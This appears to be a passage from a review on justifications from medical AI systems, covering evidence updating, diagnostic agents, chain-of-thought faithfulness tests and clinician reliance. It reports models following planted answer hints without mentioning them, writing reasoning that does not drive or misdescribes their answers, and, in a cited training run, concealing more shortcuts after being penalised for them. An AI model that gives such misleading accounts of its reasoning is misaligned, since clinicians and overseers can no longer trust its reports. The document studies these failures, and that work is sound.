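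Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to test how models estimate the chance that a patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers kept the current evidence the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate they supplied. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the models' new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. An earlier estimate can reasonably carry some weight if it sums up information that is no longer in view, but the researchers had chosen these numbers themselves. A note of "probable heart failure" in the invented patient's record could have a similar effect.

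Evidence against the outcome also tended to move the estimate less than evidence for it. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. This was partly because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained after the researchers corrected for that. The model handled redundant evidence better, moving its estimate by less than one point on average. The model in these experiments was small and predicted ventilation barely better than guessing (AUC about 0.55), so the exact figures may not carry over to leading models.

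Developers can also have a system weigh evidence by calculating probabilities instead of reasoning in prose. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an agent for microscope slides that keeps a probability for each diagnosis, updates it after every observation, and allows for unreliable and overlapping evidence. For written answers, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top score only to responses that revise the diagnosis in proportion to the new evidence and do not count related findings twice.

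### When findings conflict

Sometimes two sources disagree about a fact, as when one note records a heart attack and another says the patient never had one. The system should find out which note is wrong or tell the clinician about the conflict. In other cases the findings are all true but favor different diagnoses, as the woman's heart attack and her urine test do. The system then has to weigh the findings and mention both.

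A fixed order of priority sometimes works. *XMedFusion* (Riaz, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts chest X-ray reports with the help of similar past cases. When a past case conflicts with the current X-ray, the current X-ray takes priority, which is sensible because the past cases belong to other patients. A fixed order between a patient's own history and her X-ray would be much harder to set, since either may be the less reliable.

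*UCAgents* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to decide how closely to examine a case. Two copies of a model first read the image independently. If they agree, a reviewer checks whether the image supports their reasons. If they disagree, or the reviewer reaches a different answer, two critics each look for flaws in one of the competing diagnoses. A leader asks each critic one question and then decides. The agents are not allowed to change their positions, because the developers found that open debate lets persuasive wording draw attention away from the image.

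The critics' reports could help a clinician because they list what counts against each diagnosis. Agreement between the first two readers is less informative. Both readers are copies of one model and probably share many of its errors, so the second reading adds less information than a second doctor's would.

### MedMMV: checking several drafts against shared evidence

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedMMV*, describe a system that drafts several arguments before choosing a diagnosis:

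1. A model writes several short arguments from the notes and images, each independently of the others.
2. Three agents collect evidence. One lists the findings in the notes, one describes the images without diagnosing, and one searches the web for medical knowledge about pairs of findings. The system links the results in an "evidence graph". A checker flags statements in each draft that the graph contradicts or does not support, and the model revises the draft up to three times.
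3. The system scores each draft on its agreement with the evidence, its logic and the amount of repair it needed, then outputs the best one.

In one example, a patient's repaired Achilles tendon had torn again, leaving a 5 cm gap, and the wound was infected. A model answering directly chose to reconstruct the tendon at once because of the large gap. The gap was real, but this answer gave too little weight to the infection, which ruled out reconstruction for the time being. Because of the infection, MedMMV chose to remove the infected tissue first.

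On 238 difficult medical questions with images, the system raised GPT-5's accuracy from 67.9% to 73.6%. Physicians who rated its answers scored them higher for truthfulness than ordinary step-by-step answers (4.4 against 3.5 out of 5) but slightly lower for informativeness (3.9 against 4.2). The developers then removed one part at a time:

| Change to the system | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
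|---|---|
| Choose a draft at random instead of by score | 5.0 |
| Remove the checker | 3.8 |
| Develop one line of reasoning instead of several | 2.1 |
| Remove the agent that reads the notes | 1.5 |
| Remove the agent that describes the images | 0.6 |
| Remove the web search | 0.4 |

One question is worth 0.4 points, so the last two results could easily be due to chance. The first result is the clearest. A repaired draft chosen at random was hardly more accurate than GPT-5 alone, so most of the gain came from choosing well among the drafts. A clinician who sees only the winning draft would therefore miss important information, such as whether a draft arguing for kidney disease had scored almost as high.

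The drafts also share one evidence graph. If the image agent misreads the X-ray, the checker may replace a draft's correct reading with the wrong one. Accuracy stayed above 72% when the developers corrupted up to 40% of the graph, which suggests the system can tolerate such errors. It may also mean the answers depend less on the graph than the design implies.

### MedTRACE: confirming, revising or continuing

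*MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for missing evidence. It begins with a probability for each candidate diagnosis and a score for whether the evidence is sufficient. If the score is low, the agent picks a tool to mark regions of an image, retrieve guidelines and similar cases, or extract findings from text and heart tracings. A verifier then judges whether the result supports each diagnosis, contradicts it or is insufficient to tell. The agent confirms its leading diagnosis, revises it or continues gathering evidence, using at most three tool calls. It refers the case to a person if its confidence is low or strong contradictions remain.

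In one case, shadows on the lungs first suggested pneumonia. The agent then found a raised level of BNP (a hormone that a strained heart releases), a normal white cell count, no fever, an irregular heart rhythm and an enlarged heart. The agent raised the probability of heart failure from 39% to 89%, which multiplies the odds by about 13. A clinician can check each of these findings, but the overall increase doesn't show how much each one contributed. Several are effects of the same strained heart, so they overlap as evidence.

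The update formula has a similar weakness:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × (support − contradiction))

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", η sets the strength of the update, and the exponential term acts as the likelihood ratio. Support and contradiction are sums over the stored findings, weighted by reliability. The system discards duplicates but keeps related findings, such as an old heart attack and an enlarged heart, and the formula has no term for their overlap. It also adds up all the stored evidence in every round, although the old probability already reflects evidence from earlier rounds. Training may partly correct for these problems, since MedTRACE's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than the comparison systems' did.

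MedTRACE reached the correct diagnosis in 81.7% of cases, compared with 77.5% for the best competing system. An agent with the same language model and tools, but without MedTRACE's evidence memory and verifier, reached 76.8%. Removing the verifier lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, removing the memory by 2.9, and replacing the choice of tools with a fixed policy by 2.3. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from organizing and checking the evidence, and not only from having tools to collect it.

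Lu and colleagues also counted wrong diagnoses whose evidence did not match what experts had marked as support. The rate was 8.3% for MedTRACE and 11.5% for the best competing system. But MedTRACE was wrong in 18.3% of cases overall. If the 8.3% is also a share of all cases, MedTRACE gave a wrong diagnosis with evidence that matched the experts' annotations in about 10% of cases. A clinician who only checked the evidence would probably miss many of these errors.

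### When more evidence gives a worse answer

Extra evidence improves accuracy on average, or leaves it unchanged, for a reasoner who weighs everything correctly. Language models don't always benefit from it. In *ActiveMedAgent*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 175 test cases in which a model was right when given selected evidence and wrong when given all of it.

Their system starts with the information available when the patient arrives. A small controller then requests one more kind of evidence, such as an image or test results, or stops. The developers trained the controller on recorded runs, rewarding each request that moved the correct diagnosis up the list of possible diagnoses and subtracting a penalty for cost. They did not change the diagnostic models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In one eye case, the system stopped after reviewing clinical measurements and biomarkers, with the correct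 diagnosis ranked first. With the retinal scans added, the model ranked it fourth.

The 175 cases come from six combinations of three datasets and two models. That count alone is weak support for selecting evidence, because a true finding will sometimes mislead even a perfect reasoner. Ma and colleagues do not report the number of opposite cases for the main test, in which the model was wrong with selected evidence and right with all of it. Overall accuracy, which reflects both kinds of case, rose by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points with selection on general medical cases and skin lesions. On eye disease it rose by 13.0 and 5.8 points, but with wide margins of error.

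A separate test provides stronger evidence that irrelevant material reduces accuracy. When the researchers added two distracting items to general medical cases, GPT-4o's accuracy with all the evidence at once fell from 56.6% to 49.3%. With selection, it barely changed, from 62.1% to 61.7%. Of the 200 cases with distractors, only selection gave the right answer in 42, and only full evidence did in 18. Ma and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that less evidence is clinically better, and that the order of the evidence may have affected them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle distractions better.

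These results suggest that adding a true finding doesn't always improve a justification. A finding that is equally common under every diagnosis makes the argument longer, and perhaps more convincing, without making it stronger. But a system that selects its evidence can also stop too early, which was the most common type of error, accounting for 14 of the 48 that the researchers classified. If a system settled on heart failure after reading the woman's history and X-ray, it would never request the urine test, and its justification would contain nothing against the diagnosis.

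### A finished justification

For the 70-year-old woman, the justification might begin, "Heart failure is the most likely diagnosis, with a probability of about two in three. Kidney disease is the main alternative, and she may have both. A heart ultrasound and blood tests of her kidney function would help clarify the diagnosis." A table of the evidence could follow. This example combines invented patient details with a real study by Simkus and colleagues.

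| Claim | Source | How to check it | What counts against heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has had a heart attack, which makes heart failure more likely. | Cardiology letter, June 2019 | Open the letter and confirm the diagnosis. | Many people who have had a heart attack do not have heart failure. |
| She is breathless, and her ankles began to swell two weeks ago. | Family doctor's note, May 4 | Ask her when each symptom began, and examine her ankles. | Kidney disease can cause both symptoms. |
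| Her heart may be enlarged: 16 cm ÷ 29 cm = 0.55. This adds little, because a large heart is common after a heart attack. | Chest X-ray with the measured lines drawn on it | Measure the widths again, and check the beam direction and the depth of her breath. | The X-ray was taken from front to back and shows only eight ribs, so her heart may look larger than it is. |
| A ratio this close to the threshold is weak evidence of a large heart. | Simkus and colleagues, MRI study of 309 patients | Read the advice on ratios from 0.45 to 0.55, and compare the patients with her. | The study used back-to-front X-rays, so her ratio is probably even less reliable. |
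| Heavy protein in her urine suggests kidney disease. | Urine test, last week | Open the laboratory result and repeat the test. | Kidney disease could explain her symptoms without heart failure. |

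## Whether the stated reasons are the model's actual reasons

The woman's clinician could check every row of that table, find no mistakes, and still not know whether those facts led the system to diagnose heart failure. These checks test the second premise of the argument for justifications, that the evidence is real and applies to this patient. The patient's record can't settle the first premise, that the stated reasons produced the diagnosis, because that premise is about the model. Researchers test it by changing one thing, such as the network's weights, a fact about the patient or the written reasoning, and observing whether the output changes as it should.

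### Faithful, plausible, correct and grounded

A reason can be faithful, plausible, medically correct and grounded, or it can have three of these properties and lack the fourth. "Medically correct" here means that the finding, if the patient has it, supports the diagnosis as strongly as the reason implies. In this table, which adds some invented details about the 70-year-old woman, each reason for heart failure lacks one property:

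| Stated reason | What happened | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "She had a heart attack in 2019 (cardiology letter)." | The model copied "probable heart failure" from an emergency doctor's note and made no use of the letter. | Faithfulness |
| "She gets breathless when she bends down to tie her shoes (nurse's note)." | The model used the note. This is a recognized sign of heart failure, but many readers would find it an odd reason. | Plausibility |
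| "Her heart-to-chest ratio of 0.55 proves that her heart is enlarged (chest X-ray)." | The model used the measurement, and the sentence sounds convincing, but the ratio is too close to the threshold to prove this. | Medical correctness |
| "She wakes at night short of breath." | The model invented the symptom early in its reasoning and then based the diagnosis on it. The symptom would support heart failure if she had it. | Grounding |

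Her clinician can use the record and her own knowledge to find the problems in the last two rows, but not the one in the first.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a more exact definition. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they relate to each other. They break this down into four requirements:

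- Each stated step matters. If the model would give the same answer with a step reversed, the step is irrelevant.
- The answer depends on the stated steps and not on something else, such as a hint in the question.
- The account includes every critical cause.
- The steps follow the standards of good reasoning. This requirement is looser than the others, because a model may itself reason badly.

A faithful account can leave out most of a network's arithmetic. It only has to include what made the difference.

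A language model's written reasoning probably does not fully reflect how it reached its answer, because the model performs many calculations in parallel, while a text has to present one step after another. Barez and colleagues describe a study that examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits from column to column.

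Many developers nevertheless treat written reasoning as a record of what the model did. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. They found that 21.7% of the papers relied on the reasoning being faithful for a method or a safety argument, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI (40%).

### What the tests can show

The four main tests each look for a different sign of unfaithfulness, and passing any one of them still leaves something open:

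| Test | Sign of unfaithfulness | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize the network's weights | The saliency map hardly changes. | Whether the map marks the right causes |
| Add a cue, such as a suggested answer | The answer follows the cue, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. | Whether the other stated reasons mattered |
| Change one fact about the patient | The fact affects the answer but the reasoning omits it, or the reverse. | Whether other facts mattered |
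| Edit the written reasoning | The answer stays the same. | What led the model to write that reasoning |

### Randomizing the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned, and computed its maps again. If the original maps showed what the trained network relied on, the new ones should be completely different. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps evidently traced the edges of objects in the picture, whatever the network had learned.

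A map that fails this test might neatly outline the heart of the woman with swollen ankles even though the network has learned nothing about hearts. In 2021 Arun and colleagues ran weight randomization and three other tests on eight kinds of saliency map for chest X-rays, and every kind failed at least one test.

The test can rule out a bad method but can't show that a map is right. Grad-CAM passes, yet Chapagai and colleagues found that its maps were about as well placed for false findings as for true ones. The test also has no useful equivalent for written reasons, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish.

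### Adding a cue

A cue is something in the input that suggests an answer without being medical evidence for it. Researchers ask the same question with and without the cue. If the answer switches to the option the cue suggests, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the model's reasoning would mention the cue.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning and justified whichever option they had picked. By 2025 models could reason at much greater length, but Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted answer only about 25% of the time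 and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, repeated the experiment with medicine. They gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint |
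|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

Two of the models' explanations were unfaithful because they gave medical reasons for the answer the user had presented as correct, as if the models had worked it out from the case. Accepting such an answer is not surprising in itself. The researchers searched for mentions of the user's suggestion by matching phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. Turpin's pattern of answer positions, which they also tried, had almost no effect. Newer models may have overcome that weakness, or the exam questions may have been too easy to reveal it.

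In a hospital, a biasing cue could be an earlier doctor's guess in the notes or something in an image, such as a chest tube. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that vision-language models trained to reason mentioned biasing cues more often than other models did, but seldom mentioned subtle ones, such as the order of the answer options.

A model may mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues tested this with 50 pictures of colored shapes for which a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave the right color when there was no cue. Marks on the picture pointing to a wrong color misled the model in 44 cases, and its explanation mentioned the marks in only 7. When the researchers added a text hint for the same wrong color, the model mentioned at least one cue in 43 cases, but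 it was misled in 49. 35 of those 49 explanations mentioned the text hint but not the marks. Instructing the model to report any cues did not reliably help. On 40 of the pictures, the instruction eliminated wrong answers that came with no mention of a cue, but the model still answered wrongly 39 times.

These pictures are not medical, but they show why a clinician should not assume that an answer is sound, or that the model has listed every influence, just because the model disclosed one.

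Training can also make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which penalizing shortcuts in a model's written reasoning raised the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Changing one fact about the patient

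This test compares the effect that a fact has on the diagnosis with the importance that the explanation gives it. Imagine that a researcher runs a system 100 times on the invented patient's full record, and 100 more times after removing one fact:

| Fact removed | Runs with heart failure ranked first, before and after | Real effect | Explanations that gave the fact as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
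| The heart attack in 2019 | 80, then 78 | 2 points | 95 of 100 |
| "Probable heart failure" in an emergency doctor's note | 80, then 45 | 35 points | 5 of 100 |

These explanations name a fact that made almost no difference and omit the one that mattered most. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Matton and colleagues made this comparison statistically, using written medical questions.

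A small effect from removing a fact doesn't prove that the model ignored it, because other facts in the record may support the same conclusion. If the woman's medication list includes drugs that doctors prescribe after a heart attack, a model could still infer the heart attack without the letter.

The same problem affects another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. Each model answered the exam questions in up to five steps, and for each step it quoted the words in the question it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers consider a sign that many of the stated reasons were added afterwards. But exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same disease. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A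 good doctor could probably still name the disease with one of these clues missing.

Overall, removing a step lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. They also report that removing a step improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. Each model started with only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

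Even so, the 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls this experiment the closest attempt so far to fill the clearest gap in the field. The review found no clinical study that had compared what a model wrote with its internal processing.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts on a much larger scale. They rewrote medical exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, or by reversing a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or its severity. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. Across 11 openly available models, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, a small Llama model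 went on reasoning about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

In that example, the model failed to take in the question. The 72.9% figure is harder to interpret, because two clinicians reviewed 197 of the rewritten questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible, or at least arguable, in 98.5% of them. So it was usually reasonable for the model to keep its answer, and a faithful explanation doesn't have to mention a detail that didn't affect the answer.

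The clinicians reviewed 75 of the answers that did change, and both judged 10 to be harmful. In one, the model classed a patient who seemed to have sepsis as non-urgent after the patient's age or sex was changed.

### Editing the written reasoning

If the written reasoning produced the answer, then damaging the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short, rewording it or inserting mistakes, and then letting the model finish. The answer often stayed the same. Barez and colleagues suggest that models often have several routes to an answer, so blocking one leaves others that can still produce it. They also warn that the altered text may be unlike anything the model would write, which makes its response hard to interpret.

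Xu and colleagues applied such edits to medical reasoning by deleting steps, cutting the text in half, changing the order, replacing a decisive word or inserting a neutral sentence. In 12 of 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, average accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. Most of the models they tested also did no better when they reasoned before answering than when they answered directly. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check an answer.

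There is good evidence that these models did not need their written reasoning for exam questions, many of which they could answer from memory. But the reasoning may still have influenced their answers. The question stayed in view throughout, so a model could work out the answer again. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers become right and others wrong. One Llama model was about 12 points less accurate when it reasoned first, which would be odd if the reasoning had no effect. Wu and colleagues' finding that reasoning lowered accuracy on medical images also suggests that it influences the answer.

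### CoT-Mediate

Bhowal and Mahanta designed a more precise version of this test, called CoT-Mediate, for questions about medical images. It doesn't damage the reasoning at random. It changes one detail that ought to change the answer:

1. A vision-language model receives an image and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the reasoning with one clinical detail changed. This can be the side of the body, whether a finding is present, or its severity, size, location, density or diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini also records the implied answer, which is the one a person would give after reading only the edited text.
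3. The researchers insert the original reasoning and record the model's answer. A case is eligible if the implied answer differs from this one.
4. They insert the edited reasoning in the same way and record the answer again.

The score is the share of eligible cases in which the answer follows the edit:

score = answers that move to the value the edit implies ÷ eligible cases

For example, LLaVA-Med, one of the two models in the study, wrote of one X-ray that "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged". If the question was whether the heart is enlarged, editing "enlarged" to "normal in size" would change the implied answer to "no". A model that still answered "yes" would count as decoupled from its reasoning.

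The researchers inserted each edited text in two ways. In re-prompting, the text appears in the question under the label "Evidence", with an instruction to base the answer only on it. In prefix-forcing, the text takes the place of the reasoning that the model would have written itself, and the model continues directly with its answer. The scores for questions with a fixed set of answers, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions, were:

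| Model | Re-prompting | Prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% of 463 cases | 73.5% of 479 cases |
| MedGemma | 55.9% of 388 cases | 61.6% of 406 cases |

LLaVA-Med's 73.5%, for instance, is 352 ÷ 479. In cases eligible under both methods, prefix-forcing raised the score by 39.8 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 4.9 for MedGemma. LLaVA-Med would seem to mostly ignore its stated reasoning if tested only with re-prompting, but to mostly follow it if tested only with prefix-forcing.

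The way a passage is inserted changes the model's verdict. When the passage is labeled "Evidence", the model receives it as someone else's claim and can compare it with the image. Prefix-forcing makes the same passage the start of the model's own output. Language models learn to continue text consistently, so "no" is a natural continuation of "the heart is normal in size".

Telling the model that the text is its own does not have this effect. When Bhowal and Mahanta labeled the passage "Your own earlier finding" in the question, without instructing the model to rely on it, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 16.0% of cases, compared with 34.3% under the neutral label. MedGemma responded almost identically to both labels, but it followed a "senior radiologist's note" slightly more often than a "medical student's note" with the same wording (46.1% against 42.5%).

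Prefix-forcing comes closer to how a model works when it reasons before answering, and Bhowal and Mahanta regard it as the stronger test. But the scores are high partly because the reasoning was so short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med. When the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the only reasoning is that it looks enlarged, editing the reasoning is practically the same as editing the answer.

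The breakdown by type of edit supports this reading. With prefix-forcing, LLaVA-Med switched to the implied answer 86.0% of the time and MedGemma 74.3% when the edit changed whether a finding was present, which often settles a yes-or-no question by itself. When the edit changed the side of the body, the rates were only 17.2% and 47.4%, though these come from just 29 and 38 cases. A clinician who reads "left lung" in a justification therefore has less reason to think that the side influenced the answer, and confusing left and right can lead to treatment on the wrong side.

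Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the medical content of the edits. Some of MedGemma's answers changed because it was instructed to rely on the evidence. Removing that instruction reduced the share of answers that changed by 9.0 percentage points for MedGemma, but hardly at all for LLaVA-Med.

In another control, the researchers kept the edited text but replaced the medical image with a plain grey one. Under re-prompting, the share of changed answers rose from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma and from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med. The real image had therefore sometimes prevented the edited text from changing the answer, mainly for MedGemma. Bhowal and Mahanta suggest that LLaVA-Med's smaller rise means it kept more of its visual information once it had the text. The simpler interpretation is that the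 image had little influence on its answers, so removing it made little difference.

The grey-image result also shows that a high score isn't always desirable. The edited text usually contradicts the picture. A careful radiologist who noticed this would look again and reject the text, but a system that did so would score close to zero. MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% with its original reasoning to 47.6% with the edited version.

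Both models are small, with 4 billion and about 7 billion weights, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models, whose reasoning is much longer. LLaVA-Med answered only 57% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. All the questions come from one dataset of about 315 images. GPT-4o-mini made the edits and determined the implied answers, and no doctor checked its work. The researchers also did not run their planned check of whether the original reasoning matched the images. Prefix-forcing requires control over the text a model continues from, which the researchers had because both models are openly available.

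CoT-Mediate and the study by Xu and colleagues therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When someone changes a decisive statement in small models' reasoning, their answers tend to change to match, but the models can often reach their original answer without the reasoning. A clinician reading a justification can't tell whether the model relied on it in her patient's case.

### Whether faithfulness is needed

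Some researchers think that whether the stated reasons are the model's actual reasons matters less than it seems. When a colleague argues that the woman has heart failure, her clinician checks the facts and the logic without asking whether the colleague thought of the diagnosis first and found the reasons later, as people often do. On this view, the clinician can treat an AI system's argument the same way.

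Barez and colleagues oppose this view but give a medical example of it. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation would be unfaithful, but it would help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. They object that it could also lead doctors to trust the model too much, and could hide systematic errors visible only in how the model actually reached its answers.

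They also give three reasons for holding a model to a higher standard than a person:

- In critical fields, other people can cross-examine someone's reasoning against documents, and licensing provides a further check.
- People don't normally learn to keep their real thoughts apart from what they say, whereas training can teach a model to do so, deliberately or by accident.
- Researchers may inspect the inside of a model, but nobody may do the same to a colleague's mind.

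The second reason is the strongest, and Google's training run is an example of it. The first is weaker when a justification is well sourced, because a clinician can check an AI system's claims against the same documents she would use to check a colleague's. The third shows that faithfulness is a reasonable goal for researchers, but not that a clinician needs it.

A middle position, which Barez and colleagues partly accept, is that a model may have to write out its intermediate results when a problem is too hard to solve in one step, and those results are then part of the computation. Faithfulness would have to be tested separately for each kind of task. The stated reasoning for a diagnosis that depends on six conflicting findings might be faithful even if the reasoning for a simple exam question is not.

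### A model that relies on a hospital marker

X-rays often carry marks unrelated to disease, such as a metal letter that the technician places beside the patient to show left or right, and these marks differ between hospitals. In 2018 Zech and colleagues showed that neural networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital a chest X-ray came from. In their data, about a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so a network could predict pneumonia fairly well just by identifying the hospital.

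Suppose a classifier has learned to associate pneumonia with a marker that appears on X-rays from a hospital with many pneumonia cases. A man arrives at that hospital with a cough, a fever and a faint shadow on one lung. The classifier outputs "pneumonia" mainly because of the marker, and a language model then writes a justification that cites the cough, the fever and the shadow, but not the marker. The man does have all three findings, and they support a diagnosis of pneumonia.

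Suppose that on these findings alone, a good doctor would put the chance of pneumonia at 40%. How far the system's diagnosis should raise that figure depends on how often it says "pneumonia" to similar patients who don't have it. With invented numbers:

| | Figures from the developer's tests | At this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Says "pneumonia" when the patient has it | 90% | 90% |
| Says "pneumonia" when the patient doesn't | 10% | 85% |
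| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.06 |
| Chance of pneumonia after the system says so | 86% | 41% |

The people who say that checkable evidence suffices are right about a doctor who treats the justification purely as an argument. She checks the three findings, decides that they make pneumonia 40% likely, and orders another test. She has then used the justification only as a list of findings and ignored the system's diagnosis. If she gives the diagnosis any weight of its own, as most people would with a colleague's opinion, she needs to know which column applies. She can't learn that from the three findings, because the language model could have cited them whatever the classifier had based its diagnosis on.

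The opposite error is harder to catch. At a hospital that uses different markers, the same system may miss a pneumonia that any radiologist would see, while citing real findings in support of bronchitis. A colleague's mistakes are usually easier to anticipate, since doctors tend to find the same cases difficult. As with the chest tube, a doctor given a faithful reason ("this X-ray has the marker of a hospital where pneumonia is common") could watch for both errors.

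Even without faithful reasons, the hospital could measure the system's error rate on its own patients and warn doctors by giving them the figures in the right-hand column. It could then use the system safely, or stop using it, without learning about the marker. Local testing is probably more dependable as a warning than any of the written reasoning in the studies above.

Tests of faithfulness can miss the marker's influence. Covering the marker on old X-rays and running the system again would reveal this influence, but only if somebody already suspected the marker. Editing the written reasoning might miss it in a model that reasons before it answers. Rahimiakbar and colleagues cite evidence that an unmentioned hint can influence an answer through the reasoning itself. In the same way, the marker could lead a model to describe a faint shadow as pneumonia and then base its answer on that description.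 The model would score high on the editing test even though its reasoning never mentioned the marker.

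## Trust, reliance and when reliance is appropriate

A doctor can make a mistake by following the pneumonia classifier at the hospital with the misleading marker, or by ignoring it at a hospital where it works well. The fourth premise of the argument for justifications requires clinicians to rely on correct advice more than on incorrect advice. Many studies have instead measured whether justifications make clinicians trust a system more.

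### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's confidence in a system, and reliance is what she does with its advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues write in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

Suppose the system diagnoses heart failure in the 70-year-old woman. Whether her clinician should rely on it depends on whether the diagnosis is right:

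| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Researchers can sort cases into this table only once they know the true diagnosis. A clinician who rejects correct advice may have decided sensibly given the facts she had, but her decision still counts as under-reliance.

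Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, for example by asking how far participants agree with "I trust the algorithm" on a scale of 1 to 5. They have several measures of reliance:

- Agreement is the share of cases in which the clinician's answer matches the system's. It includes cases in which she would have given that answer anyway.
- Switching is how often she changes her first answer to match the system's.
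- Weight of advice, for numerical estimates, is how far she moves toward the system's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − system's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer judges from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is 200 days along. The system estimates 220 days, and she changes her estimate to 215. She has moved 15 of the 20 days between her first estimate and the system's, so the weight of advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that she kept her first estimate, and 1 would mean that she adopted the system's.

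She clearly relied on the system, but the number does not show whether she should have. Nicolson's team therefore checks whether the system was closer to the truth than her first estimate. If the true figure is 212 days, she was off by 12 and the system by 8, so moving toward it counts as appropriate. If the true figure is 208, she was off by 8 and the system by 12, so the same move counts as over-reliance. Her final estimate would still be slightly better than her first, with an error of 7 days, so improvement in accuracy has to be measured separately.

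### Why questionnaires and behavior can disagree

Questionnaires often measure trust in a system in general, but clinicians decide about one patient at a time. A clinician may follow a system she distrusts because she has no better idea, or overrule one she trusts because she knows the patient. In Nicolson's study, participants' errors fell by more than a third with the system's help, but by the end they were less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

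Asking about trust after every case creates another problem, because people trust advice they already agree with. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between trust and agreement. A clinician who had already diagnosed heart failure might therefore report high trust in a system that gave the same diagnosis, even if it had not influenced her.

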